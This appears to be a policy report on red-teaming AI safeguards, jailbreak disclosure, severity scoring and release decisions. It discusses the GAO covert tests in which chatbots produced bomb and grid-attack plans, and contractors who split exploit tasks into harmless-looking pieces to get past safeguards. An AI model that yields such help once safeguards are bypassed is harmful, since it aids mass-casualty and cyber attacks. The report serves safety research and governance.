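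A standing bounty brings in people with other ideas, but its rules limit what they look for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get answers to five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* adds that only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop was in scope and that testing ran from 28 April to 27 July. A real attacker could have used a separate prompt for each question, or an attack that worked only in another OpenAI product, but neither would have qualified for the full prize. Paying only the first finder in full also gives others less reason to report the same jailbreak, although several independent reports would show that it is easy to find.

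In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the original prize. It may have raised the reward because the task had become harder or because too few skilled people had applied. Anthropic's programme on HackerOne uncovered the deployment error that let part of a flagged answer through, a useful finding that the programme's own rules excluded.

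Outside researchers choose their own targets and can report weaknesses that bounties don't cover. Usage monitoring shows what actual attackers want and how skilled they are. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions Anthropic's September disclosure that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. But monitoring detects only recognisable attackers, so the most careful ones may be missing from the data. Incidents reveal failures that testers hadn't imagined, but the failures have to happen first. OpenAI, for example, built its honeypot test only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

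Comparing these sources can give a rough idea of how many jailbreaks remain unfound. Suppose internal attackers have found 30 kinds of jailbreak, outsiders have found 20, and only two kinds are on both lists. The internal team has then found a tenth of the outsiders' kinds. If the two groups searched independently, it has also found about a tenth of all kinds, which would put the total at about 300. Biologists use the same method to estimate populations by tagging and recapturing animals. Red-teamers read the same forums, so their lists probably overlap more than independent ones would, and the true number may be higher.

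### What carries over from software

Software companies have long handled outside reports of flaws through coordinated disclosure. A researcher tells the company privately, the company gets a set time to fix the flaw, often a few months, and the researcher can then publish. In September 2025 the UK institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how far this process suits AI safeguards in a post, *From bugs to bypasses*.

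Much of the practice transfers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies want each programme to define its scope clearly, deal with weaknesses from internal reviews before it opens, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, adds that developers should have mature security management first, or they may mishandle the reports they receive.

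Several questions remain open. It is hard to judge how serious a bypass is without knowing where the model will be used. The same attack may also work on several companies' models, so *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks a coordination problem rather than a bug in one vendor's product. A report sent to one company leaves the others exposed unless somebody passes it on.

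Publishing a jailbreak after a fix is also riskier than publishing an ordinary software flaw. A good software patch removes the flaw, so publishing the details mainly endangers people who haven't installed it. But a jailbreak patch may leave similar attacks working, and attackers can then use the published details to look for them. Versions of the model with downloadable weights may never receive the patch. If the jailbreak produced instructions for a weapon, those instructions stay dangerous after the company has fixed the model.

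### Secrecy, legal risk and missing channels

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that researchers often have no safe way to report the jailbreaks they find. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without its express consent, even after the jailbreaks are resolved. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that such terms make it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

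People outside these programmes also face legal risk. Looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a company's usage policy. Many companies offer security researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against good-faith testing, but this promise may not apply if the company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude them. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak there in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

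The wider industry has similar gaps. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no established channel for reports. An earlier version, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), found that only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

Developers have some good reasons for caution. If a researcher publishes a powerful jailbreak before the company can fix it, anyone can use it. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers reports through its products' feedback buttons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They tried Google's feedback forms and found that they could report a particular bad answer but not describe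 a method of attack. They also suspect a less admirable motive, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the company later.

Both critics have a stake in the dispute, since Barton-Cooper has had reports ignored and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But they quote the contract terms directly, and Anthropic has shown that more open terms are possible. Its unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other affected companies.

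Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two channels to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The harms also differ, because software companies can patch many of the flaws that a cyber jailbreak exposes, while there is no equivalent fix for a population facing a new pathogen. This justifies keeping prompts and answers secret, but not stopping a researcher from telling a government or another developer that the jailbreak exists. Under the critics' proposal, NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs but would allow these warnings, along with a general public account after a fix or a set period.

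They would eventually like an independent body to receive reports, notify every affected company and set the publication date. CERT/CC, a coordination centre, has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process. The tool depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

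### The covert tests of 2026

In November 2026 news outlets reported that federal investigators had got attack plans from popular chatbots. The original source is a GAO report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November. It shows that each of the four chatbots received only one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. The summary of a USA Today story, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026), could leave the impression that all four had helped with both.

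GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring, assigning them to the scenarios at random. Two produced information for a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacking the grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. All four suggested specific locations, and each took less than 12 hours. Every platform refused, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News.

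These tests prove that the safeguards customers had that spring could fail on very serious requests. Because the investigators posed as ordinary users, they tested whole services, including how they respond to suspicious accounts. GAO ran each test only once, so the results are poor estimates of how often such attacks succeed. If all four services had the same chance of failing and the tests were independent, four failures in four tests would give 95 per cent confidence that this chance was above 47 per cent. For any single service, one failure in one test supports a lower limit of only 5 per cent at the same confidence level.

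GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan, and it redacted specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore can't rank the companies or rerun the tests. They also can't judge how much the investigators' skill contributed, although GAO says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. According to GAO's summary, the information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. To confirm that difference, people would have to attempt the same planning without a chatbot, and the summary describes no such comparison.

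*An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* describes an earlier exercise in which analysts at the Center for Internet Security tried the same jailbreak strategy on three platforms, which makes the services easier to compare. The tests ran between August and December 2025 and covered subjects including explosives and critical infrastructure.

By the time GAO published its report, all four companies had told the agency that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, and OpenAI had released Astra. The report can't show whether the old attacks still work, but GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, and those companies can check by adding the attacks to their regression tests.

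### When to repeat the whole exercise

Regression tests, a search for variants of the original attack and a check for false alarms are usually enough for a small patch. A developer needs a new full red-teaming exercise when the threat model, the system or the available attacks have changed so much that the previous results no longer apply.

A more capable model should trigger a new round of red-teaming even if its safeguards are identical, because a successful jailbreak may now yield something far more dangerous. A product that gives an existing model new tools, more independence or access to strangers' messages, as dots may do, should also trigger one. A major change to the classifiers should too, because attackers will look for weaknesses that the old design didn't have.

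When somebody publishes a new method of attack, the developer should try it at once and run a full exercise if it works across many requests. The developer should also run a full exercise if monitoring reveals attackers more skilled than its threat model covers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack plans. A developer whose threat model covers only untrained individuals working alone would need to revise it.

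Repeated patches for the same kind of attack are another warning sign, because they suggest that the developer is blocking individual examples while other attacks of that kind still work. Ongoing outside reports of jailbreaks that internal attackers never found are also a warning sign. An incident or a successful covert test also calls for a wider search, because the people who found that failure were probably not looking for all the others.

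Developers should also set a deadline for the next full exercise, because if none of these signals appears for six months, the safeguards may be holding or the monitoring may be missing the people who get past them.

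## From a successful attack to an estimate of risk

A developer that keeps testing its safeguards will keep finding jailbreaks, but their number is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose testers find 40 jailbreaks in one model, each producing a single paragraph that anyone could find in a textbook. In a second model they find only one, but it works on nearly every hacking request and fits in a short message. The second model is more dangerous. Cost is a poor measure too, because the costs FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* don't show what an attacker would gain.

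Even the number of successful attacks depends on how a break is defined, and the same tests could be summarised as finding 11 breaks, four or none. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to write exploits for publicly documented software flaws, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that all 11 involved only requests its policy allows. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, and in the other four a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

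### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic proposed a way to rate individual jailbreaks after a dispute over how serious one of them was had led the US government to restrict Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) outlines the idea, which the company was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic then published an early draft of what it calls the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

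- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
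- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that takes days of careful prompting but yields an exploit no other tool could produce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Capability gain is lower if most of the answers are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

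The assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0, however broad or easy to find it is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, because the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with another.

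In Anthropic's example of a jailbreak that leads a model to the Log4Shell flaw, the level falls to 0 once other tools can detect the flaw. The model's output is the same, but the capability gain is now zero. The ban on lowering a score doesn't prevent this, because a new assessment starts with a new calculation. A score can also rise without any change in the model if someone publishes a technique that used to be secret. Developers therefore need to date their scores and redo them when the available tools change or more people learn the technique.

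### Adding unlike things, and who does the judging

The first difficulty is that the scale adds scores, while the risk from a jailbreak is closer to the number of people who have it, times the chance that each can use it, times the harm each could then do. Adding scores can replace multiplying, as it does with logarithms, but only if a point multiplies the risk by the same factor on every axis. Anthropic may intend something like this, since it describes the scale as logarithmic "in spirit". But publishing a jailbreak could increase the number of people who have it from three to 100,000, while another point for breadth might add only a few more tasks.

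If all four axes run from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis. The first might interest a foreign intelligence service with plenty of time and staff, while the second might slightly help many amateurs. They need different responses, so the four separate scores are more useful than the total. Assessors can raise the level of the first jailbreak, but then the result depends on their judgement rather than the arithmetic.

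A universal jailbreak known only to a company's own testers gets no points for discoverability. That score is reasonable as a measure of today's risk but a bad measure of the safeguard, because another team could find the same jailbreak next week. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and gives the example of a critical jailbreak that is easy to find, easy to weaponise and universal on a model with high uplift. This doesn't rule out a serious jailbreak that falls short on one axis. Anthropic's account of the outside tests includes no CJS scores, so readers can't tell how close any finding came to critical.

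Scoring capability gain requires knowing what attackers could do with everything else on the market. Trajectory Labs obtained four exploits by using Fable 5.1 with a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well by themselves. If so, Fable 5.1 added almost nothing. But in one of the four sessions, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components and ran the script that combined them. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks, with the same testers and the same number of hours, would test Anthropic's expectation directly.

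A company that rates jailbreaks of its own product also has a reason to prefer low scores. An assessor can get around the rule against lowering the final level by giving lower scores on the axes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have the same credibility problem that arises when software vendors score their own vulnerabilities. The newsletter would prefer that the scale belong to a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project.

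*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, rate jailbreaks. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and test it on other companies' models, which would give them better evidence about uplift than one developer has. CNAS's four axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the output is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth is whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long task that an agent carries out. It has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft.

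Tests of Fable 5 show why it matters how far a jailbreak gets. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions about software flaws within a few hours. The institute took about two days to extend the jailbreak to malicious tasks with several steps, and did not get the model to complete a long malicious task from start to finish.

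In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. An industry-wide scale would make ratings easier to compare, but it wouldn't by itself make the raters independent.

These proposals draw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS measures severity in isolation. A high score doesn't mean that anyone is exploiting the flaw or that an attacker can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS alone. Likewise, a jailbreak is far more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's live systems than against a customer service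 chatbot. A severity score can help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first. To estimate the risk, the developer also needs to know how many people will try to cause harm and how long they will keep trying.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses how well a safeguard must perform for a given level of risk. The institute helped develop one possible answer, which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer in the example already knows that the model would be dangerous without safeguards, and argues that with them it won't raise expected harm above a threshold set in advance. The assumed attacker has little relevant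 experience and less than $30,000.

The argument follows five steps from UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. UK AISI recommends that third parties gather some of the evidence or check the developer's evidence.

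The central measurement is the time red-teamers take to get past the safeguards. Experts in the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer tries to get the model to answer them, in any order, and the developer records how many hours this takes. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the model would give without safeguards. To avoid overestimating the time a novice would need, the developer hires red-teamers who are better at jailbreaking than novices, lets them use any jailbreak a novice could find or buy, and pays them well for success. The red-teamers own no shares in the company, because shareholders might prefer the model to pass.

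Account bans would interrupt red-teaming, so the developer doesn't enforce them during the test. Instead, it tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and this determines the penalty.

The next step is to turn hours into harm. Clymer and colleagues use this formula for the expected harm in a year:

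R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The chance that somebody who spends time t on the project succeeds is p(t), and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the guarded model, then compares the difference, called the uplift, with the threshold.

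Safeguards enter the formula as a delay:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker with an unguarded model makes Q requests per week, so r requests take r/Q weeks. With safeguards, getting the same requests answered takes E(r) weeks longer, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later, and some people will have given up by then. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards, and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them.

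### A calculation with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose 100 novices a year start a project to cause large-scale harm, and 10 per cent of those who finish it succeed. The project takes 60 weeks without AI and 20 weeks with an unguarded model, during which the novice makes 100 requests. People give up at a steady rate, after ten weeks on average, so the share still working after t weeks is e^(−t/10). The developer will accept at most one extra success every ten years, or 0.1 a year.

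The red team needs an average of eight hours to get each request answered, or 800 hours for all 100. It would also trigger ten bans, and each new account takes 20 hours to set up, which adds 200 hours. The total is 1,000 hours, or 25 40-hour weeks, so the safeguards lengthen the project from 20 weeks to 45.

Without AI, 0.25 per cent of the novices last the 60 weeks, which gives about 0.025 successes a year. With an unguarded model, 13.5 per cent last the 20 weeks, which gives 1.35. With the guarded model, 1.1 per cent last the 45 weeks, which gives 0.111. The guarded model's uplift is therefore 0.111 − 0.025, or about 0.086 extra successes a year. That is about one every 12 years, which is just within the limit.

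The table shows what happens if each input in turn is wrong by a factor of two in the dangerous direction.

| Input | Original value | New value | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | – | 0.086 |
| Time needed without AI | 60 weeks | 120 weeks | 0.11 |
| Novices who try each year | 100 | 200 | 0.17 |
| Chance that a finished project succeeds | 10% | 20% | 0.17 |
| Time needed with an unguarded model | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | 0.28 |
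| Time lost to safeguards, per request | 10 hours | 5 hours | 0.36 |
| Average time before giving up | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 0.56 |

Any one of these errors would put the model over the limit. The estimate depends most on how long people persist, which red-teaming can't measure. Clymer and colleagues would estimate this by surveying experts, who have few real cases to draw on. The assumed spread of times at which people give up matters as much as the average. If everybody gave up within 40 weeks, the same safeguards would stop every attempt that relied on the model.

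The input that red-teaming does measure, attackers' time per request, comes second. If the safeguards add eight hours to each request instead of ten, the uplift is 0.16 and the model fails. Dropping the bans would have the same effect. Measured times are rarely accurate to within a fifth. SC Media quotes a warning that the time the UK institute spent on Fable 5 is not a measure of the model's relative robustness, because testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

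A universal jailbreak would change the result much more. The estimate of ten hours per request assumes that attackers must find a new jailbreak for each one. If someone posts a single prompt that works on all 100, and the attackers who use it avoid bans, the delay nearly disappears and the uplift rises to about 1.33 successes a year, 13 times the limit. The increase wouldn't be immediate, because the project still takes 20 weeks. Clymer and colleagues simulate this kind of failure by letting all the safeguards fail at once, and with their example settings the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. Their hypothetical developer would have time to act, since it allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. They leave open what to do about harms that need only a few requests or a few days, for which a month would be far too long.

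Detection might reduce the risk more than this calculation assumes. The method counts a ban only as lost time, but a ban could also lead to a police investigation that ends the attempt. If each of the ten bans had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, only 35 per cent of attackers would get through all ten, and the uplift would fall from 0.086 to 0.014. Leaving out this possibility makes the estimate more cautious. A developer who wanted to include it would need evidence of how often bans lead to investigations.

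Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally more helpful than no model. They warn that choosing a pessimistic value for every input could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. The calculation is probably most useful for showing which disagreements matter. For example, two experts may accept the red team's hours but disagree about release because one expects attackers to persist for 10 weeks and the other expects 20.

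### When one attack defeats several layers

It is tempting to avoid testing the whole system by testing each safeguard separately and multiplying the failure rates, but that works only if the layers fail independently. For an input classifier, the model's refusals and an output classifier, the correct calculation is

P(all three fail) = P(input fails) × P(model fails, given that input failed) × P(output fails, given that both failed)

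The conditional rates can be much higher than the rates from separate tests. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks on three layers that each miss 10 per cent when tested alone. The input classifier misses 100. These are likely to be the better-disguised ones, so the model might comply with 60 of them, and the output classifier might miss 30 of those 60. Three per cent of the attacks then get through, 30 times the 0.1 per cent we would expect from multiplying the separate rates. Separate tests can't distinguish this case from one where all three layers miss the same 100 attacks and 10 per cent get through, or one where no attack gets past all three.

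Layers often fail together because they have something in common. A developer may train two classifiers on the same examples, so both miss whatever the examples left out. It may also base every layer on the same written policy. When the testers at Trajectory Labs split a task into permitted requests, no layer that followed the policy correctly would have blocked any of them. The safeguards did block requests that stated the overall objective, but the testers didn't state it.

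The most direct solution is to attack all the layers together, as the red team in Clymer and colleagues' main test does with everything except bans. For bans, developers can tell red-teamers when they would have lost an account, so that bans are counted for the same attacks that got past the other layers. A developer that used the average number of bans among all misusers would probably overestimate the delay bans cause, since skilled jailbreakers are likely to set off fewer alarms. Developers can also record whether each layer would have blocked each attack, even if an earlier layer had already blocked it, and use the results to calculate the conditional rates.

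Such records can change which safeguard is worth adding next. Suppose 30 of 1,000 attacks still get through. A new classifier that catches 90 per cent of all attacks, but only five of those 30, would leave 25. A check on account behaviour that catches half of all attacks, however they are worded, would leave about 15.

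## How results decide release, restriction and withdrawal

Once a developer has attacked its own safeguards and estimated the remaining risk, someone has to decide whether that risk is low enough. The decision is easier to defend if the developer wrote down beforehand which results would stop a release.

### Control indicators fixed in advance

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a rule of this kind for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and severity of harm per year. It then chooses risk indicators, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, to track how dangerous the model could be. It also chooses control indicators, such as a jailbreak benchmark or the number of jailbroken conversations per month, to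 track how well the safeguards work. For each level of danger, the developer sets a threshold that the control indicators must meet. If the safeguards fall short, development stops until they meet the threshold.

Once the developer has set any two of the risk tolerance, the level of danger and the required strength of the safeguards, the third follows. For example, in the misuse calculation above, which uses invented numbers, the developer tolerates at most 0.1 extra successful attacks a year. The risk indicator could be how long a harmful project takes with an unguarded model, and the control indicator could be how many hours the safeguards add to each of the attacker's 100 requests.

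| Length of the project with an unguarded model | Hours the safeguards must add per request |
|---|---|
| 40 weeks | 1.5 |
| 20 weeks | 9.5 |
| 10 weeks | 13.5 |

If red-teamers found that the safeguards added ten hours per request, the developer could release the 20-week model but would have to hold back the 10-week one.

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run. Strong safeguards take a long time to build, and a developer that waits until just before release will face commercial pressure to compromise.

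Deciding early also matters statistically, because a developer that chooses its measure after seeing the results can often find one that the system passes. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to score a red-teaming exercise, and a system that is too weak has a 20 per cent chance of passing each. If the five results were independent, the system would pass at least one 67 per cent of the time. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20 per cent.

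The developer also has to fix the conditions of the test, including who attacks, what access they have and how long they get. Otherwise the developer could reach any required number of hours by hiring slower attackers.

Planned indicators can't cover risks nobody has thought of, so Campos and colleagues also call for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers outside the existing categories. If they find a serious one, the developer revises its thresholds. A developer could abuse this by calling any inconvenient threshold outdated. One solution would be to let developers tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only for the next model.

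Ideally, regulators would set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. When Campos and his co-authors wrote in early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit for itself.

### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves more to judgement. The company can release a model at its High danger level only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Harm counts as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Staff choose a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold it should reach, so OpenAI does use control indicators internally. But the framework doesn't include the numbers or a formula for turning them into a decision.

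Red-teaming is one of several kinds of evidence OpenAI considers. OpenAI may look at how much effort red-teamers need to break the safeguards, whether they can open new accounts unnoticed, and how quickly staff patch a new jailbreak. Outside testers attack the safeguards if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Campos and colleagues would add independent auditors, because managers responsible for a launch may put the deadline ahead of safety.

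OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The first condition is hard to check, because each company can say that its own model adds little to an existing danger.

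Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards that a model's capabilities required. For models that might help people make weapons, red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now publishes risk reports that explain why it considers its safeguards adequate, and it distinguishes between what it will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Red-teaming still provides evidence for these reports, but Anthropic is no longer committed in advance to pausing on its own if the results are bad.

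Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. If a model reaches one, staff strengthen the safeguards, test them by methods that include red-teaming, and write a safety case. A group of senior managers then decides whether the case is good enough for general release. In doing so, they have to judge how much a particular red-teaming result should count.

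### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and to reduce the serious risks they find. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can comply. Among other things, it asks them to make safeguards robust to jailbreaks and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

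California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't prescribe a particular red-teaming exercise, so a developer that promises little testing has less to comply with.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both sets of requirements. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower level of harm than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it allows a safety margin and won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it may treat the model as if it has.

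The company also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. After release, this record could help the company decide when to reconsider. For example, if OpenAI had accepted a risk because expert attackers needed 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak, it should reconsider if a new method took two hours. Neither law sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that finding a jailbreak must take. The Commission can challenge a company's view of what is acceptable, while California mostly holds a company to its own published rules.

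### GPT-5.5 and the six-hour jailbreak

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, although the UK AI Security Institute had broken its safeguards. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over several steps.

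OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute, which had found the weakness, from verifying that the final version worked. OpenAI may have tested the fix itself.

The severity of the jailbreak depends on what it would let users do. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that the institute also tested a version of the model with reduced refusals. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on an undefended simulated network in one of ten attempts, but it couldn't solve a separate simulation of an industrial control system. In OpenAI's own tests on widely used, well-protected software, the model found promising flaws but never turned one into a complete working attack without help. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was poor judgement about which leads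 to pursue.

OpenAI therefore rated GPT-5.5 High, not Critical, for cybersecurity. At that level, its rules require strong safeguards before release, but not unbreakable ones. The company can also take monitoring, account bans and fast repairs into account, and its leadership can accept the remaining risk. The release could go ahead under these rules, but that doesn't show that the final safeguards were good enough.

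With a fixed control indicator, the decision would have depended on the threshold OpenAI chose. GPT-5.5 would have failed if its safeguards had to withstand 20 hours of attack by the institute's experts, but passed if they had to withstand five, despite a jailbreak that worked on every request. A five-hour threshold might be defensible for a model that adds little to the tools attackers already have. OpenAI would have needed to justify either threshold before it knew which one would allow the launch.

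### GPT-6 Astra and the missing Critical standard

The decision on GPT-6 Astra was harder because OpenAI's 2025 framework had no safeguard standard for a model this dangerous. If a model reached Critical, the company was supposed to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, while other work continued. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes "great cost and delays" to research. Many tasks and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still paused. Monitoring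 used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September.

These burdensome precautions show that test results can slow a company down. But only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release, and on 18 August OpenAI was still planning to revise its framework. It was therefore working out what Critical safeguards should be while preparing the first model that needed them. Campos and his co-authors want developers to avoid this situation by setting standards before training.

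OpenAI thinks that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model like Astra, and it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, counting only the computing used to run the model under attack. The attackers could often see Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them.

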